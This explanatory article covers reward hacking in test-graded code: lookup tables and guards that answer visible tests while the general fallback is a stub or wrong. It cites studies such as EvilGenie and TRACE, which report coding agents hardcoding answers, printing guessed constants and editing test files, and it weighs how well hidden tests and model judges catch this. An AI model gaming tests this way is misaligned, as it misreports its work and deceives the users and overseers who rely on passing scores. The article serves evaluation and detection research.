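# Wrong or untested general fallbacks behind special cases in graded code

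## Special cases, general fallbacks and grading by tests

People who have a lot of code to judge usually run each program on inputs with known correct outputs and count the matches. Teachers grade programming homework this way, researchers use the method to compare AI models that write code, and the companies behind those models use the count as a training signal. But a program can get full marks by picking out the test inputs and returning the right answers for those, even if it follows a broken rule, or no rule at all, for every other input.

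### How a grader works

A grader is a program that runs a solution on fixed tests and returns pass or fail, or the share of tests passed. Each test consists of an input and the expected output.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, describe a grader in enough detail to follow. EvilGenie is a benchmark, meaning a standard set of tasks for comparing systems. It has 154 hard contest problems, and the systems under comparison are coding agents: AI models that can edit files and run commands on their own. For each problem the agent gets a folder with the problem statement, a template for the solution, a file of test cases and a test script. The script takes the first test case, feeds its input to the solution, waits at most six seconds, and compares the result with the reference output. If the two agree, the script moves on to the next case. If they differ, it stops and prints the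 input, the actual output and the expected output. (In a second configuration the script allows up to three failures before it stops.)

Nothing in this loop depends on how the solution arrived at its output, because programmers can write a correct function in many ways, and a score based on resemblance to a model answer misjudges many correct programs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on a standard text-similarity measure. They therefore counted a program as correct if it passed a set of unit tests, which are small tests that each check one piece of code, typically a single function. Working programmers use much the same standard to decide whether to accept new code.

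Some graders give partial credit. Take a solution c and tests u₁ to u_G, and let O(c, u) be 1 if c passes test u and 0 if it fails. The grade in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) is the fraction of tests passed:

y = (O(c, u₁) + O(c, u₂) + … + O(c, u_G)) / G

An all-or-nothing grader returns a pass only when y = 1. Chen and colleagues preferred this strict version, noting that APPS, an earlier set of coding problems, reported the fraction of tests passed only because so few solutions passed everything that the strict score was too noisy to use. Both kinds of grader give the top mark to a program that passes every test.

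### Where test scores count

Coding benchmarks are the most visible use of grading by tests. HumanEval, built by Chen and colleagues, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of only 7.7 tests each. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reran the evaluation with more tests, and almost all the pass rates fell, by as much as 28.9%. That largest drop was in the share of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts passed. So a good number of programs had passed the original tests but were wrong. The drop does not show why they were wrong, because either an ordinary bug in the general rule or a set of stored answers could cause it.

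Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of score to train models. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt earns a reward, and training shifts the model towards whatever earned more. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 partly on 17,000 contest questions and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A contest solution had to pass hidden tests of correctness and speed, and a bug fix had to pass all the unit tests that came with the task. *Train What You Deploy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent setup for a commercial-style coding agent. The agent works in an isolated virtual machine until it finishes or uses up its budget. A checker that the agent cannot observe computes the reward only after the agent exits.

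DeepSeek also collected about 7,600 contest problems whose official tests were not public, and had one of its older models write programs that generate candidate tests. The company threw out candidates that disagreed with known correct submissions, then selected those that exposed flaws in known incorrect ones. This filter makes the tests good at catching the mistakes in those incorrect submissions, but not necessarily kinds of mistakes that none of them contained. A table of stored answers may well be one of those kinds.

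Automatic marking of student work is much older, dating to the 1960s according to *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2023). Their review of 121 papers from 2017 to 2021 found that most of the tools check correctness, typically by running unit tests. Some teachers let students see all the tests before the deadline, some show a subset, and some show none. Those who hold tests back typically do so to stop students from hardcoding return values, that is, writing the expected answers straight into the program.

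Graders outside the classroom also distinguish visible tests from held-out tests. Whoever writes a solution can see the visible tests while working. The grader's owner keeps back the held-out tests, which many writers call hidden tests, and runs them only after the solution is finished. Gabor and colleagues held back a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and did not tell the agents. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, measures how far an agent has worked to the tests instead of the task by subtracting the held-out pass rate from the visible pass rate. This comparison is fair only if the held-out tests require nothing beyond the task description, and the SpecBench tests follow this rule.

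### Special cases, guards, fallbacks and stubs

A special case is a branch of a program that handles a limited set of inputs in its own way, for example by looking up stored answers in a table. The guard is the condition that decides whether an input goes to that branch. Inputs that match no special case go to the general branch, called the fallback.

A function that averages a list of numbers needs a special case for the empty list. The fallback adds up the numbers and divides by the length of the list, which is zero for an empty list, so the division would crash the program. A careful programmer therefore checks for an empty list first and returns an agreed value or a clear error message.

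Speed is another good reason for special cases. Sorting routines often switch to a simpler method for very short lists because it is faster there, and numerical libraries store values that are slow to compute and that users often request. Gabor and colleagues, who study how to catch agents that cheat, write that special-casing is "often a reasonable thing to do" and that precomputed answers to frequent or difficult inputs can look like hardcoded tests to anyone who applies the rule naively. A guard or a table is therefore weak evidence of anything by itself, and the code behind it matters more.

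Sometimes the code behind the special cases is only a stub, a placeholder body that does no real work, such as one that always returns 0. Programmers write stubs so that the rest of a program will run while a part of it is still missing, and Zhao and colleagues give their agents starter code made up of stubs to fill in. A stub does harm when someone leaves it in place and delivers the program as finished.

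### Four versions of one function

The function `count_primes(n)` should return the number of primes up to and including n. Its grader has three visible tests, which check that it returns 4, 25 and 168 for n = 10, 100 and 1000. The function stores exactly these three answers.

```python
STORED = {10: 4, 100: 25, 1000: 168}

def count_primes(n):
    if n in STORED:            # guard
        return STORED[n]       # special case
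    return fallback(n)         # everything else
```

Here are four candidates for `fallback`. Versions A and D share a small helper that tests whether a single number is prime.

```python
def is_prime(k):               # for k >= 2
    return all(k % d != 0 for d in range(2, k))

# Version A
def fallback(n):
    return sum(1 for k in range(2, n + 1) if is_prime(k))

# Version B
def fallback(n):
    return 0

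# Version C
def fallback(n):
    return n // 2

# Version D
def fallback(n):
    return sum(1 for k in range(2, n) if is_prime(k))
```

Version A is correct but slow for large n. It goes through the numbers from 2 to n and counts each one that has no divisor other than 1 and itself.

Version B is a stub.

Version C returns half of n, rounded down, without checking for primes. This gives the right count for a few small inputs, such as 8 (four primes) and 13 (six primes), but it is too high for every n from 14 onwards.

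The bug in version D is the hardest to spot. In Python, `range(2, n)` stops at n − 1, so without the `+ 1` the loop never checks n itself. The answer is therefore one too low whenever n is prime and correct otherwise. For n = 7, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, but D returns 3 instead of 4.

The grader itself takes two lines:

```python
TESTS = [(10, 4), (100, 25), (1000, 168)]
score = sum(count_primes(n) == answer for n, answer in TESTS)
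```

In the first test of version B, the grader calls `count_primes(10)`. The guard finds 10 in the table, the function returns 4, and the grader records a pass because 4 is the expected value. The function also returns table values for the second and third tests, 25 and 168, so the line that calls `fallback` never runs. The same lines run in the same order and give the same three numbers in versions A, C and D, and would do so with any other fallback.

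| Version | What the fallback does | Where the fallback is right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | counts primes up to n | every n | 3 of 3 |
| B | returns 0 | only below n = 2 | 3 of 3 |
| C | returns n // 2 | some n up to 13 | 3 of 3 |
| D | counts primes below n | every n that is not prime | 3 of 3 |

The example is small but realistic. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on an arithmetic game in which they could cheat, then gave them HumanEval problems with up to three tests visible. One model, Qwen3-8B, had to write a function called `sum_squares`. The visible tests expected 6 for the list [1, 2, 3] and 14 for [1, 4, 9]. The model's code is like version B, but with two stored answers instead of three. It returns 6 for the first list, 14 for the second and 0 for anything else.

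### Is it reward hacking?

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring. Khalifa and colleagues define it using a proxy reward, which is 1 if the tests pass, and a true reward, which is 1 if the solution solves the task. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. If "solves the task" means "gives the right count for every n", then B, C and D count as reward hacking and A does not.

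Other rules classify the four versions differently. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) includes integrity principles for AI models that write software, which forbid special-casing evaluation inputs and hardcoding expected outputs. Version A does both, so it breaks these rules even though it never gives a wrong answer. Gabor and colleagues are more lenient, allowing that a hardcoded answer in an otherwise correct program could reasonably count as benign. Khalifa and colleagues are not entirely consistent with their own definition. On HumanEval, where they had no exact measure of the true reward, they used a second AI model to flag cheating. One of its two criteria was whether a solution copied specific values from the visible tests, which, read literally, applies to all four versions.

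Khalifa and colleagues argue that a program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones is not necessarily a hack. They give the example of a sorting solution that passes its three visible tests but omits one boundary condition, and they class it as buggy code. The fallback in D contains the same kind of mistake, which any programmer might make. Whoever wrote B may have forgotten to go back to the stub.

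For someone who wants to call `count_primes(50)`, whether the fallback works matters more than the label. Version A might be safe to use even if its author is reprimanded for it. An honest author might have written Version D, but it would still be wrong for infinitely many inputs.

Anyone who knows Python can judge the fallback in a function this short by reading it. But Zhao and colleagues point out that coding agents now produce more code than any developer can meaningfully review, and in a large program the fallback may be thousands of lines from its guard. Suppose `count_primes` scores 3 out of 3 and nobody has read the code. What evidence besides the score would show whether it is A, B, C or D?

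## Why a passing grade says nothing about code the tests never use

The score cannot answer that question, because the fallback plays no part in producing it. This is true of every program with the same structure as `count_primes`. Such a program P can be written as

P(x) = T(x) if x is in S, and P(x) = G(x) otherwise.

S is the set of inputs that the guard sends to a special case, T is whatever the special cases return, and G is the fallback. (The earlier grade formula used G for the number of tests, which is m from here on.) In the example, S contains 10, 100 and 1000, T is the table, and G is one of the four versions.

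The grader has test inputs x₁ to x_m and expected outputs a₁ to a_m, and the score is the share of tests for which P(xᵢ) = aᵢ. If every test input lies in S, then P(xᵢ) = T(xᵢ) for every test, and the score is the share of tests for which T(xᵢ) = aᵢ. This share doesn't depend on G, so replacing G with any other function leaves the score unchanged.

The argument depends on the assumptions that the special cases never call the fallback and that the grader checks only outputs. A compiler would reject some faulty fallbacks before the tests ran. Python offers little such protection because it looks up a name only when it runs the line containing it, so a fallback that calls an undefined function would also score 3 out of 3.

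A very large number of fallbacks would get that score. Suppose people only call `count_primes` with n from 0 to 1000, and the fallback always returns a whole number in the same range. The table handles three of the 1001 inputs. For each of the other 998, the fallback could return any of 1001 values, so there are 1001⁹⁹⁸ possible behaviours, a number with 2,995 digits. The grader gives all of them full marks, though only one is correct for every input.

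More tests do not help if their inputs are also in S. An author who can see the tests can add a row to the table for each new one, so 300 such tests would reveal no more about the fallback than three.

### A pass as evidence

A reviewer who has not read the code may still have some idea of how good it is. Say that, from experience with the author, she puts the probability that the fallback is correct at 70%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the effect of a pass:

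odds after = odds before × P(pass if the fallback is correct) / P(pass if the fallback is bad)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. When every test input lies in S, the program is as likely to pass with a bad fallback as with a correct one, so the ratio is 1. The odds therefore stay at 70 to 30 after the pass.

This assumes that the reviewer learns nothing about the author from the pass. Someone who gets the special cases right may be more careful, and careful people write better fallbacks. Suppose the special cases are right 99% of the time when the fallback is correct and 90% of the time when it is bad. A pass then raises the probability that the fallback is correct from 70% to about 72%. Even this small gain disappears if the author copied the stored answers from visible tests, because copying three numbers takes no skill.

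A test that reaches the fallback gives much stronger evidence. Suppose the grader adds one that the author has not seen, and a bad fallback would pass it one time in ten. A correct fallback always passes, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.1 = 10. It raises the odds that the fallback is correct from 7:3 to 70:3, and the probability from 70% to 70/73, or about 96%. A failure would lower the probability to zero, provided the expected output was right.

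The figure of one in ten is only an assumption, and the true figure depends heavily on the test. Here is what the three bad versions return on three possible new inputs:

| New test input | Right answer | Version B | Version C | Version D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 50 | 15 | 0 | 25 | 15 |

If the reviewer thinks B, C and D equally likely, a pass on n = 8 raises her confidence in A from 70% to only 78%, because two of the three bad versions also pass. A pass on n = 50 raises it to about 88%. All three fail on n = 7, so a pass there would leave only A.

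This works only if the author doesn't see the new test. An author who sees it can add `50: 15` to the table, which puts 50 in S and returns the likelihood ratio for that test to 1.

### Equal scores and equal rewards

In reinforcement learning the score becomes the reward, so A and B get the same reward. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the general problem in terms of two sets, the programs that pass the visible tests and the programs that meet the specification. The first set is far larger because the tests sample only a small part of the possible inputs. Any passing program ends the task, so the agent has "no incentive to distinguish the two sets".

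For one common form of training, the effect of equal rewards follows from a formula. Companies often train a language model to maximise its reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective writes program x with probability

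π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where π₀(x) is the starting model's probability of writing x, r(x) is the reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. They read this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Since r is the same for A and B, the exponential cancels when one probability is divided by the other, and π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B). The ratio is the one the starting model had.

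Suppose the starting model writes A in 10% of its attempts, B in 30%, and failing programs in the other 60%. Full marks earn a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and β is 0.25. The formula multiplies the weights of A and B by e⁴, about 55, and leaves the weight of the failing programs unchanged. After rescaling, the trained model writes A 24% of the time, B 73%, and failing programs 3%. The share of attempts with full marks rises from 40% to 97%, but B is still three times as common as A.

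Real training only approximates this end point, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping the training early. Without any penalty, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the objective puts all the probability on the programs with the highest reward but does not specify how to divide it among them. In the simplest mathematical model of such training, which has one adjustable number per program, each step raises a full-marks program's number in proportion to how often the model already writes that program. If B starts out more common than A, it pulls further ahead.

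B also takes less work to write, because its body is `return 0` while A needs a loop and a helper function. The difference hardly matters in a function this small, but in a compiler or a database the general code is most of the work, and agents often have a fixed limit on time or text. Any penalty for length or time, however small, breaks the tie in favour of B.

A and B tie only because A is finished and correct. A model that tries to write the general rule, with no table to answer the tests, will sometimes get it wrong and fail. If half of those attempts pass, they score 0.5 on average, while copying the expected answers scores 1 every time. Training then pushes the model away from the general rule, much as a search in experiments by Zhao and colleagues kept a lookup table instead of a real compiler.

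*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes training that went wrong in this way. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check called the verifier supplies the reward. In one experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell, until a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

Some of these flaws can be detected before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many generated answers to see whether it accepts bad ones. For `count_primes`, trying version B would be enough to expose the grader's flaw.

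### When tests do reach the fallback

Tests that reach the fallback provide real but limited evidence that it is correct. The best-known statement of those limits is in Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), which uses the example of a computer at his university that could multiply two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore try only a tiny sample, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. The machine would perform only a tiny fraction of the multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show that bugs are present, "but never to show their absence."

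Version D is wrong only on primes, so a tester could try 50, 60, 500 and 5000, none of which is prime, and get four right answers. Sion and April found something similar in a small payment service. Its specification included idempotency keys, which are codes that a client sends with a payment so that a retry does not charge the customer twice. The AI model that built the service correctly tied each key to the user. The researchers then planted a fault that tied the key to the login session instead, and the model's own tests did not detect it in any of five runs.

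Dijkstra also says, in the lecture *On the reliability of programs*, that a programmer must study a program's internal structure to argue that, if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". Without the table, version A uses one loop for both 100 and 101, so a right answer for 100 is some reason to trust the answer for 101. The guard removes that reason by sending 100 to the table and 101 to the loop.

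The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains that his remark has exceptions. If a function has only finitely many possible inputs, a tester can try them all. If the specification of `count_primes` covered only n from 0 to 1000, 1001 calls and a trusted list of answers would be enough to check it completely. Most useful programs accept far too many inputs for this.

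A cleverer checker that reads the code instead of running it runs into another obstacle, Rice's theorem. Here is one more candidate for the fallback, in which `Q` stands for any program at all:

```python
def fallback(n):
    if stops_within(Q, n):     # run Q for at most n steps
        return 0
    return sum(1 for k in range(2, n + 1) if is_prime(k))
```

This function always finishes. If Q runs forever, it gives the right count for every n. If Q stops after k steps, it returns 0 for every n from k onwards. The function is therefore correct exactly when Q never stops. A procedure that could decide whether any given `count_primes` is correct could also decide whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

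Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved the general result for the sets of numbers that a function can list. If some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can decide for every function whether its set has the property. Rice showed that this still holds for functions that always finish, like the one above. In the modern form, which Sakharov gives in the MathWorld encyclopedia, only trivial properties of programs are decidable. These are properties of what a program computes, not of its text, and a property is trivial if all programs have it or none do. "Returns the right number of primes for every n" is not trivial, since A does and B does not.

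Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for every program. Rice added that special methods will exist for particular functions, and version A is easy to check because its loop applies the definition of a prime to each number from 2 to n. A single counterexample is enough to show that version B is wrong.

### The record with human programmers

Pass/fail testing has a good record, which seems to conflict with the argument above. The computer scientist Tony Hoare once expected large programs to be dangerously unreliable. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), he conceded that they had turned out far better than predicted. He cited an analysis of several thousand deaths linked to dependence on computers, which attributed only ten or so to software errors. Telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code.

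Hoare argued that tests mainly check the methods and people that produce the code, so a failed test should lead managers to look for the cause in the way the team works. Programmers who kept failing were moved to easier tasks, and the most reliable code came from teams that had survived ten years or more of testing and deadlines. Designers also had to defend their decisions to colleagues. In Bayesian terms, these practices made a piece of code more likely to be correct before any test of it ran.

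When most fallbacks are correct to begin with, a passing grade looks more informative than it is. If 95% of a team's fallbacks are correct, 95% of those in passing code will be correct too, even if no test reaches them. Users will see that passing code usually works and may credit the tests. This probably explains part of the record Hoare describes, because the standard tests that companies reran after each change to a large system reportedly executed less than 30% of the code. The unexecuted code did contain errors, though, and extra tests aimed at it kept finding them right up to the last line.

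Human programmers also sometimes write code to fit the tests. Teachers hide tests because some students hardcode the answers. Hoare warned that programmers under time pressure might adapt a program to pass its tests without meeting the rest of its specification. He advised designing many more tests than there would be time to run and choosing among them at random at the last minute.

Optimising against the tests rewards any attempt that passes, and it can make a general solution less likely in the first place. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) tested language models on puzzles that ask for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, often listed the label of each train instead, which is like writing a lookup table with no fallback. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not trained this way, did not do this.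 The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone proves little, but the paper also reports controlled training runs. Training with a verifier that checked only the labels produced the shortcut, while training with one that also tested each answer on restated versions of the puzzle, where a list of labels fails, eliminated it.

If the prior probability that the fallback is correct drops to 10%, passing tests that never reach the fallback leaves it at 10%, so nine out of ten passing programs have a bad fallback. Even passing the hidden test from the earlier example, which a bad fallback passes one time in ten, raises the probability only to about 53%.

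Code that passes its tests is not always overfitted to them. Sion and April gave Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, precise specifications for three small services and ran each task five times. The finished program passed all the hidden tests in all 15 runs. The model could see the visible tests and could have stored their answers, but Sion and April found no overfitting. They think the strong model and precise specifications may have prevented the problem, and they note that other researchers have found it on larger tasks and under stronger optimisation pressure.

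## The forms a bad fallback takes

The connection between the special cases and the fallback determines which faults the grader can catch. If the special cases never call the fallback, the score does not depend on it. Programmers can also connect the two so that the fallback runs during every test, but even then some bad fallbacks get full marks.

### The fallback never runs

The original `count_primes` has this form, and so, on a much larger scale, does the lookup table that took the place of a compiler in experiments by Zhao and colleagues. The guard does not have to look for particular values, though. It can also cover a range:

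```python
import math

def count_primes(n):
    if n <= 1000:
        return sum(1 for k in range(2, n + 1) if is_prime(k))
    return round(n / math.log(n))      # no test gets here
```

The first branch counts primes correctly for every n up to 1000. The last line instead divides n by its natural logarithm, an approximation that is poor at this size. For n = 10,000 it returns 1086 instead of 1229. Between n = 1000 and n = 1001 the function's answer drops from 168 to 145, although the number of primes up to n can never fall as n grows. None of the three tests goes above 1000, so they never run this line, and a reviewer who searches the code for copied test answers will not find any.

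*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 ways a coding agent can cheat. These include partial implementation, which means writing only the code that the tests run, and dead code insertion, which means adding unused code to make a program look more complete. A long, plausible fallback that no test runs could be either of these, or an honest attempt that nobody has checked.

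### The fallback runs and Python discards the result

Python dictionaries have a `get` method that returns the stored value for a key, or a default value if the key is missing. With it, a programmer can shorten the function to one line:

```python
def count_primes(n):
    return STORED.get(n, fallback(n))
```

Unlike the version with a guard, this one runs the fallback even when the answer is in the table, because Python evaluates all the arguments of a call before making the call (eager evaluation). For `count_primes(10)`, Python first runs `fallback(10)`, which returns 0 if the fallback is version B. Python then calls `STORED.get(10, 0)`, which finds 10 in the table and returns 4. Nothing uses the 0, and the grader records a pass.

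A longer program can do the same thing less visibly by storing a general result in a variable and overwriting it with a table value many lines later.

This mistake is easy to make in good faith, since `get` with a fixed default such as 0 is common in Python. The tests run the fallback but check only that it finishes, so a fallback that crashes or exceeds the grader's time limit fails tests it would have passed behind a guard, while one that returns a wrong number still passes. A programmer who adds a print statement to the fallback will see it run in each test and may wrongly conclude that the tests check its answers.

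`STORED.get(n) or fallback(n)` avoids the wasted call, because Python evaluates the right side of `or` only if the left side is empty or zero. But a stored answer of 0, which is correct for n = 1, also triggers the fallback.

Replacing a computed result with a stored one can be harmless. Gabor and colleagues describe a program Claude wrote for a problem whose tests required an exact number of decimal places that varied from test to test. The program calculated the answer and, if it matched one of a few known values such as 33.4, printed that value in the expected format. A wrong answer would not have matched, so the tests still checked the calculation. GPT-5, acting as a judge, called the program a hack, but the human reviewers disagreed.

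### The fallback fails and an exception handler returns a value

When a Python program hits an error, it raises an exception, which stops the program unless an exception handler catches it. A handler can therefore hide a fallback that does not work at all:

```python
def count_primes(n):
    try:
        return fallback(n)
    except Exception:
        return STORED.get(n, 0)
```

Suppose the fallback calls a function `sieve` that nobody has written. Each call raises an exception, the handler catches it, and the table supplies 4, 25 and 168. For n = 50, which is not in the table, the handler returns 0.

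Some fallbacks fail only on some inputs. A programmer could count the primes up to n recursively, by taking the count for n − 1 and adding 1 if n is prime and 0 otherwise. Python normally stops a recursion after about 1000 nested calls, so this fallback would pass the tests for 10 and 100 by itself but fail on 1000, where the table would supply the right answer. The fallback would be right for n = 900, but for n = 5000 the function would return 0.

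Handlers like this have legitimate uses. For example, a weather app may show the last saved temperature when the server does not respond. But `except Exception` catches nearly every kind of error, including one caused by a misspelled name in the fallback.

The table shows the scores of five fallbacks under each of the three arrangements. In the column headings, "guard" is the original function, "default" is the one-line version with `get`, and "handler" is the version with `try`.

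| Fallback | Guard | Default | Handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| B: returns 0 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| C: returns n // 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| D: never counts n itself | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| crashes on every input | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The grader catches crashes but not wrong numbers with the default, and wrong numbers but not crashes with the handler. Version D passes everywhere because no test input is prime.

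### The fallback returns a constant that is usually right

A fallback can also earn its marks without a table. In simplified form, a program that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, submitted for a contest problem looked like this:

```python
if n <= 3:
    print(count_by_trying_every_order(values))
else:
    print(0)
```

For n up to 3, the program tries every possible arrangement and counts the valid ones. The number of arrangements grows so fast that this soon becomes too slow, so for larger n the program prints 0. In tests with larger n, the grader compares this 0 with the expected answer. Claude explained the choice in a code comment: "Most test cases with large n likely have answer 0".

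How often this works depends on the inputs. If 0 is the right answer for 90% of the inputs the tests are drawn from, a fallback that returns 0 passes ten random tests about 35% of the time. If 0 is right for 99% of them, it passes about 90% of the time.

The program comes from the EvilGenie experiments of November 2025, in which Gabor and colleagues ran three coding agents on the benchmark's 154 problems, drawn from LiveCodeBench. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each had ten minutes per problem and could change the test files. Gabor and colleagues call a program heuristic if it does not solve the problem in general but uses a method that works for many or all of the tests.

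Nine of the problems turned out to be ambiguous, meaning that the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. These are the results on the other 145:

| Outcome | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Legitimate but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hardcoded test cases | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Heuristic | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
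| Edited or deleted test files | 0% | 0% | 4.1% |

Hardcoding was rare. Codex did it once and Claude Code three times, and Claude Code stored only a small part of the test answers. Heuristic programs were much more common, and Claude Code wrote nearly all of them, 30 in total. Of these, 24 failed some of the visible tests, and three others passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one.

The remaining three passed every test, visible and held-out, without solving the problem in general. Gabor and colleagues attribute this to a poor spread of test cases. The held-out tests were a random sample of the original ones, so a gap in the original set was likely to be in the held-out set too.

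The agents hardcoded far more often on the nine ambiguous problems. Codex did so on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. One of these problems requires a pair of numbers that satisfy a condition. For the input 1, any pair of the form (A, 1) is valid, but the grader accepts only (20250126, 1). No general method would produce this pair except by luck.

### Newer models

Companies have since replaced the models in those three agents. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) ran nine ambiguous EvilGenie problems five times with each of eight newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models cheated in 85 of the 360 runs (23.6%), hardcoding answers in 50 and editing the test files in 35. The rate was close to zero on nine well-specified problems.

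The 23.6% figure is too high as an average for current models because Gomez had screened out six other models that cheated too rarely to be useful in the experiment. Rates also varied widely by problem, from 2.5% to 77.5%. Gomez counted heuristic programs separately from cheating, so these figures do not show whether newer models still print 0 as a guess as often as Claude Sonnet 4 did.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks, including some that involve no code. It reports that every leading model in the comparison exploited flaws in the tasks, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least.

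### When only the special case is wrong

Faulty tests can also produce the reverse problem, a correct fallback behind a wrong special case. *IMPOSSIBLEBENCH* describes a benchmark that deliberately changes tests so that they contradict the task. If a test requires `is_prime(7)` to return `False`, an agent can write a correct `is_prime` and put `if x == 7: return False` in front of it, which makes the function wrong only for 7.

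GPT-5 did something similar in EvilGenie. One problem asked for positive integers, but a faulty test expected the answer 3 and 0 for the input 27. The model added a special case for perfect cubes that gives such answers, and excluded 1 because another test expected −1 there. Several of the models Gabor and colleagues used as judges took this for an honest mistake. They could not see the tests, so they could not know that the special case matched one.

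### How well readers spot a bad fallback

EvilGenie allows a direct comparison between held-out tests and judges that read the code. Across all 154 problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, which looks suspicious. Seven were hacks and three were heuristic. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were correct but too slow for the largest test and one missed an edge case. Each of the four failed only one held-out test.

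The judges were language models that received the problem statement and the program, and classified each program as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. Gabor and colleagues tested seven models as judges of programs written by Codex and Claude Code. On the well-specified problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Gabor and colleagues conclude that judges are much more effective than held-out tests, which missed the three heuristic programs and raised four false alarms.

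That conclusion rests on little evidence. Codex and Claude Code hardcoded only four solutions to well-specified problems, so a perfect record there means four detections. People reviewed only the programs that some automatic method had flagged, plus a sample of the rest, so they may have missed hacks that the judges also missed. On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged two solutions and missed two hacks.

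Later audits support using both methods. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports on GPU programs that models wrote to run faster than a standard library. An audit with two model judges found six confirmed hacks among the fast programs that had passed a hidden test suite.

Judges do much worse on long records of work. Deshpande and colleagues' TRACE benchmark contains 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, averaging about 26 messages each. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, with instructions to make the cheating subtle and let it emerge gradually. Three software engineers checked them and rejected about a fifth, leaving these 517, of which 268 contain a hack and 249 do not.

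The engineers did not always agree on whether a conversation contained a hack. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On average, they rated the difficulty of detection 2.5 out of 5, where 2 means a few minutes of reading and 3 means about a quarter of an hour.

The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged one conversation at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Deshpande and colleagues sometimes describe the 63% as the share of hacks found, but by their own definition it is a macro F1 score. An F1 score combines the share of flagged conversations that are really hacks with the share of hacks that the model flags. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hacks and for clean conversations. Flipping a coin for each of the 517 conversations would score about 50%, which is higher than GPT-5.2's 45%.

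Most of the errors were missed hacks. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged conversations one at a time, it never flagged a clean one, but it missed most of the hacks. Models were fairly good at naming the type of hack when an agent had edited tests or targeted particular test inputs. They were worse with badly built solutions, which they often attributed to poor engineering. They are likely to explain a wrong fallback behind a plausible guard the same way, and sometimes that explanation is correct.

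Task size seems to explain much of the gap between EvilGenie and TRACE. *IMPOSSIBLEBENCH* reports that model judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on short contest problems, but the same judges caught only 42–65% on changes to real software with many files.

What the judge can see also matters. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to label attempts at contest problems by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The judge received the original and final tests, a comparison of the two, the finished code and the results of running it. When people checked 305 of the labels, with some help from a language model, they agreed with 97%. These programs were also short, so the result is weak evidence about large ones.

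Jiang and colleagues recorded whether an attempt took a shortcut separately from whether it worked. In 150 cases, code with a shortcut also passed all 12 hidden tests for its problem. Some of these programs may resemble version A, with a correct fallback behind a needless table, and others may have had a bad fallback that the tests happened to miss, but the count doesn't distinguish between them.

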